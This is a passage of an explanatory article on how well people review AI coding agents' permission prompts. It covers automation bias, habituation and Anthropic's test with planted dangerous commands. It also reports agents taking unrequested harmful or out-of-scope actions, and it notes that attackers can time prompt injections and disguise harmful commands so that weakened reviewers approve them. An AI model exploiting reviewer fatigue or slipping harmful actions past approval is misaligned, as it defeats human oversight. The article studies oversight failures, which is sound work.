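Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The timing suggests that they didn't stop to think about what they saw. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it went through the readings at their normal speed.

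In a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most advanced aid, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation straight after the final wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four couldn't correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, but it was much lower. Only one student had taken in the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

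These numbers are small, but they add a third possibility to Skitka's two, which is that people can go through every step of a check without taking in the result. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a serious problem for anyone who audits approvals, because a log of a reviewer opening the right file and scrolling to the end would look the same whether or not the reviewer took in the contents. More evidence in the prompt wouldn't have helped most of these five students either, since they already had the evidence on their screens.

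Actively discounting the evidence seems to have been the rarest of the three. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention playing the central role in both. In their model, both depend on the person, the situation and the automation. A reviewer with good judgment may therefore approve a bad command because they never applied that judgment to it.

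Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, in individuals or in teams. Skitka found that training cut commission errors by about a third, which is compatible with their conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

### The first failure

When automation has always been right, people often handle its first failure worse than later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. It matters for approving AI agents' actions because many reviewers will have seen hundreds of good requests before they see a harmful one.

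The second Berlin experiment tested how much one earlier failure of the aid helps people catch a later one. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end. In between, the aid was right either five or twenty times. Of the 44 students who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before, 9 followed the final one, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

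The early failure lowered students' trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. Over two hours of work, students who had seen a failure at the start opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and this gap remained even after their trust recovered. Asking reviewers how much they trust an agent may therefore not show how carefully they check it.

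The protection against actual errors is less certain than the totals suggest, because nearly all of it came from the shorter sessions. After five correct diagnoses, 6 of the 22 students who hadn't experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had. After twenty, the figures were 3 of 22 and 2 of 22. These groups are too small to show whether the benefit lasts or wears off. The result still supports staging failures during training, and this may apply to people who review agents as well as to plant operators.

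Students weren't significantly more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Of 44 students, 6 did so after five correct diagnoses and 5 of 44 did so after twenty. This seems to conflict with the idea that over-reliance keeps growing as long as nothing goes wrong, but most of the change may have happened before the comparison began, because the shorter session lasted half an hour and Parasuraman and colleagues had seen detection fall off after about 20 minutes.

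Earlier experiments by Bahner, Manzey and colleagues used nearly the same life-support task. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 75% in another. Most of those who followed it hadn't checked it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail during practice checked less. The results vary too widely to treat any one of these percentages as the error rate for people in general.

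How an aid fails also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to an aid that was always right, then had it give either wrong advice or none. Both failures hurt performance, but accuracy fell much further when the advice was wrong. People who get no advice at least know that they have to work out the answer themselves. When an AI agent asks permission for a harmful action, the request looks like all the others, so the person approving it gets no such signal.

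### Is complacency a folk model?

Some researchers reject the idea of complacency. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

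The first two charges describe an easy mistake to make. An investigator who infers complacency from a missed failure, and then says the failure was missed because of complacency, is reasoning in a circle. So would be a company that found a harmful command among its approved requests and blamed a complacent reviewer. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to concentrate on what people do and rely less on guesses about their states of mind.

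In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a reply defending three of the field's main concepts: trust, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on). They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that evidence could prove claims about them false. Complacency wasn't one of the concepts they defended, so the reply doesn't settle whether it deserves the same status.

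The Berlin experiments offer a better defence of complacency as a concept. Manzey and colleagues defined it as opening fewer readings than a diagnosis required, and measured it separately from whether the person got the diagnosis right. This makes the concept open to refutation, because complacency could have explained all the commission errors or none of them. In the first experiment it explained 7 of 18, and the other 11 students had checked everything they should have. The definition also describes what people do, much as Dekker and Hollnagel recommended. "Looking-but-not-seeing" is harder to defend this way because it is a claim about attention, inferred from timing and from what a handful of people could remember.

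Hollnagel and Dekker go further in a later paper, *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), arguing that the whole field treats variation in how people work as a defect to remove, even though this variation keeps imperfect systems running. Experiments like these can hardly show that benefit, because the experimenter decides in advance which answer is right and any departure from it counts as wrong. In real work, a person may skip a check because they know something the designers of the procedure didn't, and Hollnagel and Dekker cite evidence that breaking a rule is sometimes safer than following it.

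The remaining objection, that the idea is being stretched too far, is the hardest to answer for approval prompts. Most of the participants were students, and Manzey and colleagues point out that their experiments had to compress changes that take months or years at work into a few hours. Their participants had also trained for hours on a system with nine possible faults, and the readings always showed clearly when the aid was wrong. Many reviewers of agents don't have these advantages, and a command often doesn't show what it will do.

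## Is it unreasonable to stop reading prompts that are almost always harmless?

In most of the experiments with pilots and plant operators, the researchers counted every missed failure as a mistake, because checking was part of the participants' job. A programmer's job is to produce software, and reading each command takes time from that work, which the agent was supposed to speed up. After approving several hundred harmless commands, the programmer also has some evidence that the next will be harmless. If a prompt wasn't worth reading, skipping it isn't disuse as Dzindolet and colleagues defined it.

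### How often is the alarm true?

How often an alarm is true depends on the base rate, the alarm's catch rate and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that set it off. The base rate times the catch rate gives the share of all actions that are harmful and set off the alarm. The harmless share times the false alarm rate gives the share that are harmless and set it off anyway. So the share of alarms that are true is

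(base rate × catch rate) / [base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate].

Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is harmful and the agent asks before every command. Harmful and harmless commands then both produce a prompt 100% of the time, so the formula gives back the base rate, and only 0.1% of prompts signal real danger. The user can't tell from the appearance of a prompt whether this command is worse than the last.

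The base rate here is a guess. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Presumably someone wanted most of those actions, though reversible actions can also do harm.

A filter could limit prompts to suspicious commands. In one test, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Suppose the filter flags that share of harmful commands and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 100,000 commands are harmful, it flags 89 of those and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The user then sees 1,088 prompts instead of 100,000, and about 8% of them are for harmful commands.

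That is roughly 80 times better than before, but 11 out of 12 alarms are still false. For half of them to be true, the filter would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless commands. The filter also misses 11 harmful commands, which now run without a prompt. Parasuraman and Riley based their warning about alarms for rare dangers on the same arithmetic.

### Crying wolf

When people neglect an alarm that has often been false, researchers call it the "cry-wolf effect". Magpies do this too. In an experiment described in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, they heard a series of eight alarm calls. When there was no snake, the share of time they spent on the lookout fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the eighth. When there was a snake, it fell only from 72% to 56%. Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, since both groups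 heard eight calls. The birds that saw no snake seem to have learned that the calls were false alarms.

Frequent false alerts don't always lead people to neglect true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers that aircraft were getting too close together, 47% of which were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond more slowly. The companion article, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), notes that false alarms do cause cry-wolf behaviour in health care and in systems monitoring.

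The controllers may have escaped it because they were watching the traffic themselves and didn't depend on the alert. They often acted before it came. A programmer who clicks through prompts while doing something else has no independent view of what the agent is doing. About half the controllers' alerts were also true, while the share of approval prompts that flag a real problem is likely far lower.

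*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) studied a conflict alert system with a record closer to that of approval prompts. Experts classified 313 alerts, nearly all of those in the data, as false. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said the false alerts had increased their workload and 38% said they had become less aware of the situation. The survey can't show whether anyone missed a true alert.

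### Missing what is rare

Psychologists have found a related problem in people who search images for something that is rarely there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, was present in about half the images with searches in which it was present in at most 30%. Miss rates in this kind of experiment can rise from 10% to 30–40% just because the target is rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

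Rarity had no reliable effect on d', the measure of how well people can tell targets from other things. But it made people demand much more evidence before reporting a target, raising their threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Similarly, the invented reviewer could still recognise a dangerous command but had become reluctant to refuse anything. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that radiologists and airport screeners were less prone to the shift than novices.

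The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts. Few of the experiments tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, and harmful commands are probably that rare. The shift was greater when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Approving a command and seeing nothing go wrong is a bit like getting that feedback, so an approver might become more reluctant to refuse each time it happens.

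Some of this is rational, because in signal detection theory the best threshold also rises as targets become rarer. If refusing a harmless command is as bad as approving a harmful one, a reviewer should refuse only when what they see is at least (1 − b)/b times as likely to come from a harmful command as from a harmless one, where b is the share of commands that are harmful. That threshold is 1 when half of all commands are harmful and 999 when 1 in 1,000 is. But if approving a harmful command is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold of 999 falls to about 1, and the reviewer should refuse on quite weak evidence.

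People don't seem to make that correction fully. In experiments reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding people more for finding rare targets helped, but rarity still affected their searches more than reward did. A programmer who knows that a leaked password would be a disaster may therefore still search for signs of one less carefully than the risk warrants.

The effect is also hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. They instead mixed in test images that always contained a target, and told people afterwards that the target had been there. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and this helped them find more of the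 Ts in the ordinary images.

But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit depended on how often each letter had appeared in the tests. Practice at finding one letter did little to help them find the other. A company that plants fake harmful commands to keep its reviewers alert might similarly find that they get better at spotting commands that delete folders but no better at spotting one that steals a key.

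### Twenty years of clicking through warnings

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because following it takes a lot of effort and the losses it prevents are usually small. His best example was the warning about a problem with a website's security certificate, which confirms the site's identity. As far as he could tell, every one of those warnings was a false alarm.

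Browser data from a few years later broadly fitted this view. In 2013, Chrome users clicked through 70% of certificate warnings but only 23% of warnings about malware (malicious software). *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that users' responses to malware warnings depended on their history with the site, and that they consistently heeded warnings about sites they had never visited. So they were using what they knew to decide which warnings to believe, although familiar sites can be hacked too.

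False alarms were only part of the explanation, though. Firefox users clicked through only 33% of certificate warnings in the same year. When Google redesigned Chrome's warning to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, even though the warnings were no more accurate than before.

Browsers have changed a good deal since, and newer studies look at prompts in which a website asks to use the camera, learn the user's location or send notifications. *"Shhh...be Quiet!"* (2021) reports that 74% of Chrome's permission prompts were about notifications, and that people granted only 10% of those on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. People habitually refuse these prompts because they lose nothing by it and can get on with reading the page, whereas refusing an agent's command holds up the task. In both cases people give the answer that gets the prompt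 out of the way, so a 97% approval rate for agents and a 90% refusal rate for notifications on desktop computers could come from much the same behaviour.

*Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024) is more favourable to users. It draws on four weeks of data from more than 100 million Chrome installations and on answers from 25,706 people about decisions they had made. Most gave a rational reason. This counts against the idea that everyone clicks blindly, though people can invent reasons after the fact.

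Users of AI agents may face a cruder choice, with few good ways to read only the important requests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that these often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that was hard to inspect or control. They also note that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

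### When does reading pay?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that we can't call an operator complacent until we work out how often the operator should have looked. An operator can't watch several instruments at once, so the best policy is to check each at a rate that depends on how often it goes wrong and how serious a missed fault would be. An operator who does this will still miss some faults. In their view, an operator is complacent only when checking less often than the best rate, and checking more often wastes attention that the other instruments need.

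*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best rate of monitoring for a flight simulation in which automation did one of several tasks, and applies it to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation was constant and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than they should have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which growing complacency would not produce. The model also implied that the best way to monitor was the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against using Moray and Inagaki's argument as a general excuse for looking less at reliable machines.

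The argument needs some adjustment for approval prompts, because each prompt appears only once. A gauge that goes into the red often stays there until somebody looks, so an operator who checks every few minutes will find most faults, though a little late. Reading fewer prompts works only if the person can pick out the ones likely to be harmful. Someone who reads one prompt in ten at random can catch at most about one harmful command in ten.

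For a single prompt, let p be the chance that the command is harmful, d the chance that reading would reveal the harm, L the loss that refusing would prevent, and c the cost of reading. (Earlier, c stood for the catch rate.) Reading pays if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose reading a command properly takes 20 seconds and the programmer's time costs $60 an hour. Then c is about $0.33. If p is 0.001 and d is 0.5, reading is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about $670. The table shows how much this threshold varies with the circumstances, using the same cost of reading and the invented filter from the alarm calculation.

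| Situation | p | d | Reading pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before every command | 0.1% | 0.5 | $670 |
| The same, but the command's text rarely reveals harm | 0.1% | 0.05 | $6,700 |
| The filter has flagged the command | 8.2% | 0.5 | $8 |
| The filter has let the command through | 0.011% | 0.5 | $6,000 |

A bad test command on a laptop with recent backups is unlikely to cost $670, so a programmer is probably right to skip that prompt. A bad command on a live customer database could cost a hundred times as much, and the programmer should read that prompt. Almost any command the filter has flagged is worth 20 seconds of reading.

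Even a careful reader can have very little chance of spotting the harm in a prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deploy a project by running a program called `./tool`. The agent proposes exactly that command, but the program also overwrites one of the project's source files, leaving only a comment where the code had been. A reviewer couldn't learn this from the prompt, and the program itself is compiled into a form made for computers, not people, to read. In a second example, a command to update a database also deletes three of its tables.

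The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. Half of the reports were under about 0.9 kilobytes, roughly a long paragraph, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of what the command did. The approver in these tests was a model, but such a report should also help a person, because it raises d without adding much to c. Without such evidence, it can be reasonable not to read a prompt that contains nothing useful. The prompt is then at fault, but the harmful command still runs.

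### What the rule leaves out

Users have to guess p, and experience is a poor guide to rare events. Someone who has seen n harmless commands in a row and no harmful ones can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. After 300 commands the limit is 1%, and if p really were 1%, reading would be worthwhile for any possible loss above about $67. It takes about 3,000 harmless commands to bring the limit down to 0.1%. These limits also assume that the person would have noticed any harm. A programmer who didn't notice that a command had copied a password to a stranger's server would count that command as harmless.

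The size of the loss is just as hard to learn. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful commands cost $10 to put right and the other costs $100,000. The average is about $1,010, well above the $670 threshold, so reading the prompts is worthwhile. But most people will have met only the $10 kind, and would conclude from experience that it isn't.

The loss may also fall on somebody else. The programmer spends the 20 seconds, but the employer or its customers suffer if their data leaks. A programmer who counts only their own losses may be rational, but will read less than everyone else would want. This limits how far Herley's argument applies here. He was writing about people who ignored advice meant to protect themselves, and they were entitled to decide that reducing their own risk wasn't worth their time. An employer will be harder to persuade when its staff make the same decision about its database.

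The most serious difficulty is that p isn't fixed. An agent misreads instructions more or less by chance, but an attacker can choose when and where to plant a prompt injection. The attacker can also make the harmful command look like the ones users always approve, which lowers d. Such attacks become more worthwhile as more people stop reading. A programmer's record of harmless prompts comes mostly from periods without attacks, so it's least useful during an attack.

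It still isn't sensible to read every request to run the tests, but a user should estimate p for the current request rather than the average one. This requires the specific trust that Lee and See described, and a user can act on it only if the prompts are still switched on.

### What users of coding agents do

Many users have switched off permission prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt, and 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

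A rule that allows `npm test` fits the reading rule well, because it stops prompts that are rarely worth reading. Most of the rules in Anthropic's data seem broader. Anthropic's figures are 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any command to an interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows anything in Python allows almost anything. Users with such a rule have stopped most of the prompts, including the ones that would appear during an attack, without deciding which commands deserve attention.

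Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look bad. The figures also leave out how much the agent could damage. Turning off prompts on a disposable machine with no passwords on it is sensible because L is small, but it counts towards the 25% just as much as turning them off on a work laptop because they were annoying, which is a clear case of disuse.

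Anthropic's study from February gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

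That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same numbers. A person who approves every step can stop the agent by answering "No", and has little need to interrupt. Once the prompts are gone, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent mid-task, so the interruption rate could rise even if people were paying less attention. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start with manual approval because it was the default. The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on automatic approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

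Why people interrupt agents matters more than how often they do it. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the top five. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, about twice as many developers stepped in over a misunderstanding as over a risky command.

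People also intervened often in *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to publish. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code as when they wrote much of it themselves. Yet sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote it all. So people can correct an agent often and still miss many security problems. The comparison can't show that weaker review caused the gap, because the sessions came from different people working on different projects.

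Experienced users seem to have moved their effort from approving steps to steering the work, which may well be the better strategy for catching a misunderstood task. As a defence against harmful commands, it looks much more like disuse. If users were weighing p, d and L, they would keep the prompts for commands that could do serious damage and drop the rest, but rules that allow anything in Python remove the prompts for dangerous commands too. Watching the agent is a poor substitute for those prompts, because half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it.

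## How often do people catch a dangerous action in an approval prompt?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test that planted harmful commands to measure how many of them people would stop, which usage data don't show. The test appeared in the announcement that made Anthropic's automated check the default.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

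Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

### What the person adds to the automated check

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining numbers are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
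|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The figure for the check alone is 89.0%, so the person adds about half a percentage point.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have refused 13.6%, or about 16. They refused 5.2% of the commands that the check allowed and 14.6% of the ones it blocked. Assuming that the testers' decisions didn't affect one another, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments. The most likely reason is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the model. Multiplying the two miss rates would suggest that 9.5% of the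 commands get past both reviewers, but 10.4% did, a gap that would matter more if the human reviewers caught more.

In real work, the person might add more than this. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version of the check had let through and found that the check had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users are well placed to correct that mistake because they know what they meant. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment gave the testers little chance to show this advantage. But a person who reviewed only what the check had let through would see harmful commands about one-ninth as often as before, and people tend to miss a larger share of harmful commands when they are rare.

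The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that overstepped the agent's instructions, the check missed 17%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because the check didn't monitor some file edits.

### Can people tell a dangerous prompt from an ordinary one?

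A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have the same catch rate as these testers. To rule out random refusal, we need to know how often they refused ordinary, harmless prompts. Some testers answered more than 50 of these, so Anthropic could probably have calculated the rate, but its announcement doesn't give it.

The nearest substitute is how often Claude Code's users refuse prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of them, and in August that they approved 97%, so the share refused fell from 7% to 3% between the reports. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The people answering prompts may also have changed, since some users had moved to the automated check or turned prompts off. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way. Users are willing to say no to the agent in other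 settings, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents.

If we treat 3% as the false refusal rate,

d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78.

A reviewer who reads nothing has a d' of 0, and the careful reviewer in the earlier invented example had 2.85. So people seem to notice only a little about a dangerous command.

This estimate is rough because one rate comes from testers in a study and the other from customers doing their own work. The testers' d' was about 1.2 if they refused only 1% of harmless prompts, and about 0.2 if they refused 10%. The customers' 3% refusal rate also includes refusals that have nothing to do with danger, such as refusing a harmless command because it is useless. The rate of real false alarms is therefore probably below 3%, which would make d' somewhat higher.

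The formula also assumes that every reviewer gets some impression of danger from every prompt. But perhaps about one in seven testers read the prompt and recognised the danger, while the rest approved without reading. The catch rate would then be about the same, and a clearer description of the command would not help most testers. Experimenters could distinguish these possibilities by giving each person several dangerous prompts and checking whether the same few people refused them all, although the first prompt might make everyone more cautious.

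### Why did testers catch less in longer sessions?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The overall refusal rate was 13.6%, and it would probably have been lower with longer sessions. The share of dangerous commands that the automated check blocked stayed about the same throughout.

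The obvious explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt after many similar ones have led to nothing. Another is fatigue, since people who had answered 50 prompts had usually been working longer. A third is selection. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Only testers who got through 50 prompts could be in the later group, and some may have got that far because they approved everything quickly, while careful readers may have finished the session before reaching 50. The catch rate would then be lower later even if nobody's attention had changed.

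A change in the same people over time is harder to explain by selection. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on the code was 22% lower in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

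However, the agents' code may have improved, which would justify both more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't rule this out. Better code can't explain the decline in Anthropic's experiment, because the testers should have refused every planted command. The two studies offset some of each other's weaknesses, but reviewing finished code over several months is a different task from answering prompts during one session.

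Habituation and fatigue are harder to separate, because people see more prompts the longer they work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An experiment could keep session length constant and vary the number of harmless prompts. If people who saw more prompts caught fewer dangerous commands, that would be evidence of habituation. If the number of prompts made no difference but people still did worse late in the session, fatigue would be more likely.

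The rate at which testers refused harmless prompts would also help show whether they became less able to recognise danger or just more reluctant to refuse. If their ability stayed the same, the fall in refusals of dangerous prompts from 17% to 5% means that their threshold for refusing rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, a kind of shift also seen in people who search for rare targets in images. Refusals of harmless prompts should then have fallen too, for instance from 3% to 0.5%. If those refusals stayed at the same level, the testers had become worse at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

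Habituation probably explains part of the fall from 17% to 5%, since people also habituate to other alarms that are nearly always false. But the fall isn't a reliable measure of how much a typical person's attention declines, because some of it may be due to which people reached the fiftieth prompt.

### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers had nothing to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nobody would let them do real damage in a study. A developer whose files or customers are at risk has more reason to read a prompt, and knows the project well enough to notice a command that doesn't belong. These differences may have made the catch rate lower than it would be at work. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, which could have raised it.

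It isn't clear how much the testers knew about programming, which matters because someone who can't read a shell command is unlikely to recognise a dangerous one. The announcement calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption on its chart, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, calls them "paid developers".

Expertise may help less than expected, though. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé made the agent favour a particular job candidate. With only a warning at the start, participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases. The rate was 6.8% for people with advanced technical expertise and 9.6% for everyone else. This gives no sign that experts do better, though the difference is too small to show that they do worse. An alert that interrupted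 the work when the agent's output was suspicious raised the overall rate to 25%. The study asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, rather than asking them to approve or refuse an action, so these rates aren't directly comparable with catch rates for approval prompts.

As with its usage figures, Anthropic had a reason to want this result. A vendor recorded the testers' answers, and a difference of 800 to 6 is too large to be chance. But Anthropic decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and its check is meant to block such commands. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands suited the check.

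Willison, a software developer who often writes about the security of AI agents, agreed that constant confirmation requests wear people down. He pointed out that the check still let 11% of the commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of task.

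### What other studies have found

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Anthropic's experiment, but two smaller studies measure both catch rates and false refusals in the same people, which makes their estimates of d' more trustworthy.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands, allowing or denying each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the ones the task required. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers using a conventional approval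 prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of harmless ones.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful share of prompts | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | 3% (from product users) | About 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Yan | 34 non-developers | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

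People caught far more harmful requests in the two studies where such requests were common, as expected from research on rare targets. But they may not have been much better at recognising danger. If Anthropic's testers refused 0.9% of harmless prompts instead of 3%, they had the same sensitivity (d') as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers and were just more reluctant to refuse.

Participants in the two smaller studies had only 12 or 18 decisions to make and no programming to do in between, so they could give the requests their full attention, like the people in the flight simulators whose only task was monitoring. They still approved between two-fifths and just over half of the requests they should have refused.

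Some of the actions people approved were hardly dangerous. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but a traveller might welcome it. Only 7 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the catch rate to about 68%. Yan's measure therefore combines people who failed to notice an extra action with people who noticed it and were willing to accept it. Anthropic's planted commands left less room for disagreement about what was acceptable.

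Yan also tested having a model approve some of the harmless actions and leave the other decisions to the person. Another 44 participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven excessive actions. They blocked 53.9% of those actions, so removing eight harmless prompts brought no visible improvement. But both versions had so few prompts that participants had little time to become habituated.

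OpenAI has published less about how well people review its agent's requests. Trębacz and colleagues name reviewer fatigue as one reason users approve commands they don't fully understand, but they don't report how often people catch dangerous ones. To see whether OpenAI's reviewing model was too strict, they tested it on requests that users had approved, and the model approved 99.1% of them. They took a user's approval as a sign that the request was acceptable, but if OpenAI's users review prompts as poorly as Anthropic's testers did, some of those requests may have deserved a refusal.

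In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so people seem to take more care where the risk is more obvious. But among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They would need to adjust for this because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

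*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the action was approved automatically, so the user saw no prompt. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files.

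## Do people catch more when they review plans, logs or finished work?

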